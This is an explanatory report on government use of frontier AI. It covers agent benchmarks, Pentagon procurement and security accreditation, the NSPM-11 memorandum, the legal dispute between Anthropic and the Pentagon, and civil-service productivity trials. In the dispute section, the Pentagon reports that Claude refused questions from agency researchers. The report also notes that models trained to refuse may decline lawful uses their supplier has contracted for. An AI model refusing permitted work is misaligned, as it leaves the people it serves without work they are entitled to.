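# How governments would use frontier AI, and which uses would drive competition between states

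## Frontier AI and the work of government

Frontier AI in government is the use of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models by ministries, intelligence agencies and armed forces. The subject covers both the everyday work of officials, much of which is reading and writing, and the rivalry between states that see AI as a source of national power.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. In late 2026, the leading public examples are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, both from American companies. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools such as a search engine or a code editor, with little human input between steps. Developers train a model once, at great expense, and users then run it many times. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather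 than train it. A government that has an excellent model but too little inference compute might be able to run only ten copies when it wants ten thousand.

Most frontier AI companies sell access to their models but don't release the weights, which are the numbers set during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, including a government that the developer's own government considers a rival.

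In military strategy, deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected losses too high or its success too unlikely. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines to preserve this ability, because an enemy would have to find the submarines before it could destroy them.

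### What the models can do at the end of 2026

The most widely quoted measure of agents' abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* the unit is the time that a skilled person needs for a task. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time, the fitted chance that the model succeeds has the form

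p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: at t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve stands at 0.8. Both numbers describe how hard a task a model can manage. Neither tells anyone how long an agent can safely run unattended.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of early October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, and an early version of the company's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reached about 17.4 hours. At 80% reliability, the Mythos figure drops to about 3.1 hours. A curve through those two points implies that Mythos would fail roughly one in eleven one-hour tasks. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. Estimating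 a 50% horizon requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, and the set had too few long ones. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

METR extended the set in November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the headline result from The Information: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier figures in hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to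 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Models do worst on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models show the same weakness in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of task ranged from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users.

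In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's figures are in hours, partly because METR times people who are new to a task, and an insider may do it several times faster. Naam attributes the rest of the gap to the messiness of real work, which is common in government offices.

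### Six kinds of government work

This section divides government work into six kinds to consider what a model could do in each. The tasks in the table are examples, and governments may not have used a model for any of them.

| Kind of work | A concrete task | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Civil administration | Sort ten thousand public comments on a draft regulation by the objection each one raises | An official rereads a sample |
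| Intelligence | Translate a batch of intercepted messages and flag any that mention a missile shipment | Another source contradicts the summary, perhaps months later |
| Cyber operations | Find a flaw in a router's software and write code that exploits it | The code works or it does not |
| Military command | Propose ways to move a brigade across a river with the bridges and fuel at hand | Planners can check the fuel at once; the enemy tests the rest |
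| Advice to leaders | Estimate how a rival government would answer new sanctions | The rival answers once, and nobody sees the alternatives |
| Weapons research | Propose materials for a more sensitive submarine detector | A laboratory makes and measures samples |

The right-hand column matters because of how developers improve their models. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score, works best where software can do the scoring, as in coding and mathematics. Models are therefore likely to be strongest in cyber operations and the computational parts of weapons research, and least dependable as advisers to a president. This is an inference from tests on tasks outside government, and government systems have their own difficulties, such as old databases, secret data and rules on who may see what.

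In most of the six examples, the model would provide decision support, which means it would sort information or propose options while a person makes the decision. A human in the loop is a person who must approve a system's output before it takes effect. If an agent broke into a router on its own initiative, no person would have made the decision or approved the action beforehand.

### OpenAI's account of AI and national power

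Better paperwork would not obviously alter the balance of power between states. The fullest attempt by an AI company to identify what might is *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI issued on 6 February 2026. The paper covers general systems that plan, reason and coordinate, and leaves out narrow tools such as image recognition. It draws on published research and on conversations with 18 named people. They include former White House and Pentagon officials, among them the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and the former navy secretary Richard Danzig; senior managers of the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories; the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; and OpenAI's own chief economist. All 18 belong to American institutions, so the paper offers no view from Beijing or London. It quotes some of the interviewees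 and describes other opinions as common without giving a count, so it is hard to tell how widely an opinion was shared.

The framework describes three pathways by which AI could affect national power. AI could change what force a state can use and what attacks it can deter, chiefly by speeding up the science behind weapons and defences. It could change which resources a state needs, if computing power came to matter the way oil and steel have. And it could change how well a state understands its competitors, for example by inferring a secret from facts that nobody thought to protect. Cyber operations, military command and weapons research fall mostly under the first pathway. Intelligence and advice to leaders fall mostly under the third, and civil administration barely features in any of them.

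Pruet and colleagues' central finding is what they call "deep technical uncertainty". For each pathway they list technical questions that nobody can yet answer, and none of their interviewees claimed to be able to predict the outcome. They observe that lasers and hypersonic missiles are unpredictable too, but that experts disagree about whether AI will let small groups undermine states, which they do not about lasers. A defence ministry that plans decades ahead can therefore find a respected expert to support almost any assumption about AI.

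Some of the questions may be settled sooner than expected, including how long encryption will protect a state's secrets. In early December 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter, that recent advances in code-breaking had led American security agencies and several large technology companies to urge a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. He was still waiting for the details to become clearer.

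All four authors worked for OpenAI, which supplies AI models to governments, and much of what they recommend would suit a supplier, such as closer collaboration with AI laboratories, more hands-on experience for officials, and more attention to national computing capacity. Their admission that AI's effects are unknown is more credible, since a seller gains little by telling customers this. But they use this uncertainty to argue for acting soon, and AI companies hold much of the information that would reduce it. Their list of questions is still useful, but their sense of urgency needs support from people with less at stake.

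### Three meanings of a lead

Which state is ahead in an AI race depends on whether a lead means better models, more computing power or wider adoption. Adoption means using models in an organisation's everyday work, beyond buying or testing them. A state can lead in one of these without leading in the others. Experts consulted for RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) expected the United States to keep producing the breakthroughs, while China might do better at building existing AI into its workflows and weapons. That forecast dates from 2023, but the distinction between producing breakthroughs and adopting AI still applies.

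Analysts measure model quality with indices that combine many tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found Fable 5.2 ahead on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, when it ran at its most expensive setting. With Fable one setting lower, the top models tied at 62 points. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same country, however, so a better measure for rivalry between states is the open-weight lag, the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score. Any government with the hardware can run the open-weight model, so the lag limits how long a closed model on public sale can keep its owner's country ahead. Pruet and colleagues write that only a few countries produce frontier models and that many groups are "not far behind", but they don't give the gap in months. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a follower 3.6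 months behind has half the leader's horizon, and one a year behind has about a tenth.

Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration, by October 2026, to AI. Outsiders cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A foreign government trying to judge the size of an American lead has less evidence than METR had.

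Computing power is easier to count, at least in principle. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most models, dedicated to AI. They give no matching figure for China, so the estimate doesn't show which country leads. They propose two better measures. National Inference Compute would be the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time between a government's decision to commandeer computing capacity and that capacity being ready. In a crisis, a country with more chips spread across private firms could be at a disadvantage against a rival with fewer chips already connected to its armed forces.

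Adoption is the hardest of the three to measure. Roughly one person in ten worldwide used large AI models by early 2026, according to Pruet and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own research. But the number of users doesn't indicate how much each person uses the models. Within OpenAI's research staff, the median person used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, and someone at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If use varies almost tenfold among people who build the models, the number of licences a ministry holds will be a poor guide to how much its staff use them. A better measure would be the share of an agency's routine work that staff now do with a model, and how much of the output they keep.

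How much a lead in frontier AI matters depends on the use. A tax office that adopts a good model a year after its foreign counterpart loses a year of savings. A navy whose submarines become detectable a year before its rival's could lose its second-strike capability, and some writers fear that a large enough lead would bring decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one actor could prevail over all others against their will. Predicting competition between states therefore requires knowing what governments would use frontier AI for, how well it would work there, and which of those uses would give a state reason to get ahead of its rivals when it could often wait and copy them more cheaply.

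## How a frontier model reaches government users

Before officials can use a frontier model, the supplier and the government have to agree on a contract and terms of use, get the system through a security check, install it on a government network, connect it to the agency's data and train the staff. The best-documented case is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

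### From contract to desk

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The sums are ceilings, so they don't show what the Pentagon has spent.

Terms of use cover both the supplier's handling of government data and the government's use of the model. The data terms have caused little trouble. The military version of ChatGPT keeps data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train on it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A Pentagon instruction on software development, in force since 8 September 2026, requires similar terms for AI coding services. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, suppliers must also let officials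 audit the service, and software teams must record which model and version they used. Limits on what the military may do with a model have caused far more trouble, and the Pentagon lost one of its suppliers over them.

The Pentagon sorts cloud systems into security levels, called Impact Levels, by how sensitive their data is. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest level for unclassified data and covers sensitive material such as personnel files. IL6 covers classified data up to secret, and IL7 covers top-secret and other highly sensitive material. The level applies to the whole environment that hosts a model, so approval at IL5 does not carry over to IL6.

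Installation is harder at the two upper levels because they involve classified networks, which are government networks cleared for secret or top-secret material and kept apart from the internet. With an ordinary subscription, the developer runs the model on servers it controls and can replace it overnight. On a classified network, a copy has to run on machines inside the network, and the developer can't easily repair or update it from outside. Anthropic's Claude was the first of the four companies' models to work on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir, a software contractor.

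Without access to agency records, a model can edit a memo but can't predict which spare parts will run short. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and moves supplies for the armed forces, handles roughly 13 billion transactions. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, the agency's chief information officer describes an effort to establish one authoritative source for data that staff now look up in several systems. A similar effort across the Department of Defense covers 800 data sources.

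Connecting the data creates a new security problem, because a model can combine properly protected records into an assessment more sensitive than any of them. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* includes a hypothetical example from a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, in which a model with access to maintenance schedules, equipment records and deployment plans is asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The executive has security products to sell, but the point is sound. An accreditation based only on the sensitivity of the inputs would miss this risk.

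Training has lagged behind access. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its website for commercial AI models, on 9 December 2025. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on staff computers, and at least one senior army official and colleagues wondered if hackers had sent it, Quiroz-Gutierrez writes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to a machine. One Pentagon team embeds with units, builds tools with them and relies on trained enthusiasts to spread the results. Its leader says that, by the team's own figures, an agent built this way cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15.

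The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to oversee responsible use, is understaffed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

Of the Pentagon's about three million staff, 1.3 million had tried GenAI.mil after five months and 1.7 million had by the end of August. The Pentagon reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months, an average of roughly 3 to 14 per user per month, so many of the 1.3 million must have used the site only occasionally.

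### The wait for ChatGPT

GenAI.mil opened with only Google's Gemini, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow soon. OpenAI agreed terms in February 2026, and DefenseScoop reported on 9 February that the Pentagon was adding ChatGPT. Staff got access to ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. That was nearly seven months after the DefenseScoop report and about a year after the contracts of summer 2025. These releases were all for IL5, the least demanding of the three levels.

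At the latest doubling rate for METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best AI agents can manage more than triples during a 203-day wait. Anthropic's most capable model changed at least twice between November 2025 and late 2026, and the best model overall changes more often because several companies are competing.

The model staff received may have been less than seven months old, because a supplier may be able to put a newer model into a service once it is accredited. A second model from the same company should also need less negotiation than the first. The 203 days therefore measure how long it took to bring in a new supplier, and the delay for each later model could be much shorter. It is unclear how much of the 203 days went on security checks rather than contract details or engineering.

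### NSPM-11

The White House has acknowledged the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use, and President Trump ordered agencies to close it. His order is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, and it has four pillars:

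- Adoption: agencies must give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products won't do.
- Assurance: systems must be reliable and controllable, and no company or adversary may be able to disable them.
- Accountability: commanders and agency heads remain answerable for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

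Most of the practical orders have deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

| Due date | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons; issue rules for AI in national security systems; issue a classified annex; plan computing capacity, including secure data centres and a test range |
| 3 October 2026 | Speed up the purchase of new models from several suppliers; help willing AI companies protect their technology; start sharing data and models between agencies; begin setting up a reserve of outside experts; create a training curriculum; draw up common standards for security and testing |

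There is little public evidence of which deadlines the agencies met. The annex is secret, and the security and testing standards go to White House officials before any publication, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a document is finished or late. The directive on autonomous weapons should be the easiest to check, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon updated it on time. ChatGPT and Grok became available on GenAI.mil before the October deadline for faster purchasing, but the Pentagon had started working on both before the memorandum existed.

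The assurance pillar contains the strictest rule for suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to prevent the use of a system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a supplier could not withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns about the military's use of it.

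A supplier that runs a model on servers it controls can still switch it off, even if a contract forbids it. To prevent this, the government would need its own copy of the weights on machines it controls. The rule also works against the first pillar. Developers update their models often, and if each material change needs approval, staff may wait for improvements that the public already has. The memorandum does not define a material change, so which updates need approval depends on how officials interpret the phrase.

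Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, as far as the law allows. They can terminate for default, when a supplier has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), read the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. By June, the Pentagon had been in a dispute with one such company for months.

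### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September, it asked for the model to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

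In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label the Pentagon normally reserves for foreign adversaries. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

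Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the Pentagon had used this law unlawfully and had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's use of that law by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because the laws are worded differently, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

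The Pentagon's first argument concerns reliability. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes this evidence and the department's fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. Cutting off the company's remote access would not remove the danger, because a developer can train restrictions into the model before delivery. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). There is also a democratic argument that an AI company's managers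 should not have a veto over lawful military operations, because neither voters nor Congress elects them, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law.

Anthropic argues that openly refusing a contract term is different from sabotage. It told its customer about both limits, and the customer could have bought from someone else if it disliked them. Judge Karen Henderson took a similar view in her dissent, reasoning that the law does not cover a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions. Anthropic also argues that the majority has extended a law against hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to any government contractor, and that Hegseth did not give the company the notice and chance to reply that Congress required. The majority agreed that he had not followed the procedure but called the error harmless. Judge Lin found that officials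 had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

A promise to allow only lawful uses may also protect less than it seems to. Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, is Pentagon policy that the department can rewrite itself, and Trump ordered an update three months after the designation. A company worried about autonomous weapons could reasonably want a limit in its own contract, which the government can't change alone.

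The Pentagon's reliability argument is a good reason to keep Claude out of a weapons system or a live operation. The order also allows the department to stop contractors from using Claude to draft routine documents for it, and the argument is a weaker reason for that. The majority's reasoning could apply to other companies too, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. A model may refuse a lawful use even when its supplier has signed a contract for all lawful uses.

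The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. The California injunction remains in force, and the Washington ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

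In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with other suppliers to put frontier AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks "for lawful operational use". Reports differ on whether seven or eight companies were involved. DefenseScoop lists eight: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Some supply models and others supply the computing infrastructure. It was unclear at the time how many already had approval to operate on those networks, so the announcement is better evidence of a plan than of eight working services.

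Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the experience had taught the department that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible". He wanted a mix of proprietary and open models. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can lose one and keep the capability, but it has to pay for accreditation and integration for each one. Kahn thinks staff who can compare answers from different models also learn faster where each one goes wrong.

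### Open-weight models and foreign suppliers

A government that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids much of this dispute. The developer can't switch the model off, and the government can retrain it to remove refusals. Chinese agencies are well placed to do this because Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their strongest models. Local governments, including districts of Shenzhen, began installing DeepSeek's models for office work in early 2025. Chinese military researchers have also adapted foreign models. A 2024 paper, written partly by researchers at the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool they built on Meta's Llama to answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but a licence is hard to enforce against a foreign army that already has the weights. The paper described a research project and doesn't show that Chinese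 troops use ChatBIT.

An agency that uses an open-weight model still has to secure the system, connect its data, train its staff and find enough inference compute. But if it does this faster than a rival, it can make up for having a weaker model. Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind the best closed one, and a Chinese ministry installs it in one month. If an American department takes seven months to install the closed model, its staff would get a model of the same quality at the same time as the ministry's staff. These numbers are only illustrative, since there is little public evidence on how quickly Chinese agencies install new models.

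Countries without a leading developer have to choose whom to depend on. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025 that includes using AI in public services. France has a domestic developer, Mistral, which has a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry. A country that buys American models depends on the American government as well as on the company. A British ministry could ask its supplier for a clause like the one in NSPM-11, but the clause would not bind the American government, which could restrict exports or press the company to withdraw. The ministry could keep an open-weight model installed and tested as a fallback, though that model would be weaker.

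## Civil administration

Civil administration is the everyday work of ministries and agencies, such as answering letters, deciding claims, maintaining software and writing rules. A mistake in this work can deprive someone of a benefit or asylum, but it seldom threatens national security. There is plenty of evidence that governments use AI for this work, but much less that AI improves it.

### Counting the uses

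American agencies have to report their uses of AI to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which published its latest inventory on 14 April 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the inventory lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, which had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. A use case is one application of AI to one purpose, and agencies can list one that is still only planned.

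The total's growth rate depends on which 2024 figure is used. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 1,757, which means the total more than doubled. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133, which means it rose 69%. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the growth.

The closest Japanese figure is about 40 applications on Gennai, a platform that Japan's Digital Agency built for some 180,000 officials. UA.News' *Japan adds AI agent to platform for 180,000 civil servants* reports this figure, citing The Japan Times. The comparison is loose because an American entry may be one office's pilot, while a Gennai application serves officials across the government.

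Inventories don't show how many people use a tool or how often, and they mix frontier models with older kinds of AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) examined 11 agencies and found that only 282 of their 1,110 use cases in 2024 involved generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. The Justice Department says its own list is incomplete because of limits on sharing information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the federal inventory also omits whatever the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, did with AI.

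The biggest gap in the records is for the uses that affect people most. Agencies marked 445 entries as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is the main basis for an important outcome. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required risk information, such as details of testing, monitoring or appeals. Outsiders can't tell whether an agency failed to test a system or tested it without recording it.

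Few officials may use generative AI even where it is widely available. In surveys by the nonprofit InnovateUS, 51% of US public servants starting an introductory AI course had never tried it, Noveck reports in *تبنّي الذكاء الاصطناعي في الدوائر الحكومية الأميركية... عقبات وآفاق*. People who sign up for a beginners' course are less experienced than most, so the share of all officials who have never tried it is probably lower.

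### Drafting and summarising

To summarise a long report, an official gives it to the model and explains who will read the summary. The model writes a draft, which the official checks against the source, corrects and sends out as a briefing or an email. The typical errors are fluent sentences that the source doesn't support and omissions that a reader can't notice without having seen the source.

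The clearest measurement comes from a randomised trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland, reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). Each person chose a document task or a data task and took a baseline test without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work with or without a tool running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the tool.

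In the document task, staff answered questions about insurance companies' reports. Those with AI scored 2.21 on average, 17% higher than the 1.89 for those without it, and took 33 minutes instead of 50. Adjusting for people's backgrounds and baseline scores reduces the gain in quality to about 12%. In the data task, staff analysed a large insurance dataset. Those with AI did worse, scoring 32.3 out of 40 against 36.5, and there was no significant difference in time.

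AI helped most when the answer was in one section of the document. When the task required collecting information from throughout the document, staff with AI did worse than staff without it. This is a serious weakness for government work, because a briefing for a minister must often combine facts from many places.

Later experiments outside government had more favourable results. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that AI made consultants, data analysts and managers faster and raised the quality of their work by 18%. However, participants earned twice as much for a high-quality result, so they had an incentive to check the AI's output. Officials on a fixed salary may lack that incentive.

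Britain has run much larger trials with weaker controls. From September to December 2024, 20,000 government employees had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook and other office software. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The experiment had no control group, and the figure comes from 7,115 survey replies. Respondents picked a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts used the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes.

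The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by surveying 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. After adjusting for job, grade and attitudes to AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. But the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured their work before the trial. A US State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves staff two hours a week, or 24 minutes a day. The three figures are close, but all are estimates by users or officials, so they could share the same bias.

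### Why minutes saved differ from measured output

People who report time savings from AI have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) shows how inaccurate such guesses can be. The department issued 1,000 Copilot licences for three months and analysed 300 work diaries, in which staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

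Analysts then counted the time as lost if the user had thrown away the output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This cut the average saving on data analysis from two hours to 36 minutes, and turned a saving of an hour and a half on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it.

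| Task | Saving in the adjusted diaries | Observed time with / without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5 with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 36 min | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Presentation slides | none | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 |
| Summarising a report | 48 min | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 12 min | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 |

Staff believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but in the observed tasks it made people slower and less accurate. They reported saving 12 minutes on an email, but the observed saving was 13 seconds. Eleven people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the users may have had different skills from the non-users. Still, the results suggest, as the Irish trial's did, that AI helps with documents and hurts work with data. Both studies used systems from 2024, and newer models may have reduced or removed the weakness with data.

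Staff also don't always use the time they save to do more work. Some told interviewers they spent it on strategy, others on training or a lunchtime walk. The department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. But the department had collected little data on productivity, so it could have missed a gain.

### From minutes to full-time posts

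Ministers may want to know how many posts those minutes are worth. If N officials have access, the number of full-time posts is

posts = N × a × (m − c) × u / d

where a is the share who use the tool, m the minutes each user reports saving per day, c the checking time that those reports leave out, u the share of saved time that becomes useful work, and d the length of the working day. A 37-hour week gives a day of 444 minutes. The table applies the formula to an imaginary ministry of 10,000 officials.

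| Assumption added at each step | Useful minutes per user per day | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saves the reported 26 minutes | 26 | 586 |
| Only 80% of staff use the tool | 26 | 468 |
| Checking takes 8 minutes that users didn't count | 18 | 324 |
| Half the remaining time becomes useful work | 9 | 162 |

The 26 minutes and the 80% come from the British experiment. The last two assumptions are only illustrative. With 2 minutes of uncounted checking and 90% of the time put to use, the result would be 389 posts. The result therefore depends heavily on two quantities that the large British surveys didn't measure. The 80% also overstates daily use, because it includes anyone who used Copilot at least once in a month. At the Department for Business and Trade, about 30% of licence holders used it on an average working day.

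The ministry couldn't cut 162 posts either, because the saving is nine minutes a day for each of 8,000 people, and managers would have to reorganise the work before anyone could leave. The ministry would also have to pay for the tool. Two McKinsey consultants write in FedScoop's *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase* that many American agencies got frontier models for $1 or less for the first year, but that those introductory prices are ending. Agents cost more to run than chatbots because each task takes many steps.

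### Deciding individual cases

The British Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview. The other searches official information about the applicant's country and summarises what it finds. A caseworker reads the summaries, which they are supposed to check against the sources, and decides the case. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both tools as aids to caseworkers.

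A summary can leave out an arrest or make consistent testimony look contradictory. A legal opinion quoted by EIN, an immigration-law information service, stresses that both tools write new text instead of just organising the sources. Unlike an index, which sends the caseworker to the original passage, a summary can make reading that passage seem unnecessary.

The minister Norris (2026) told Parliament in *Asylum* that caseworkers in the pilots who used the summarising tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, and that the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The samples were modest. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the summarising tool was used in 334 cases and compared with 95 without it, and the search tool was used in 270 cases and compared with 214 without it. The time savings don't show that the decisions were as accurate.

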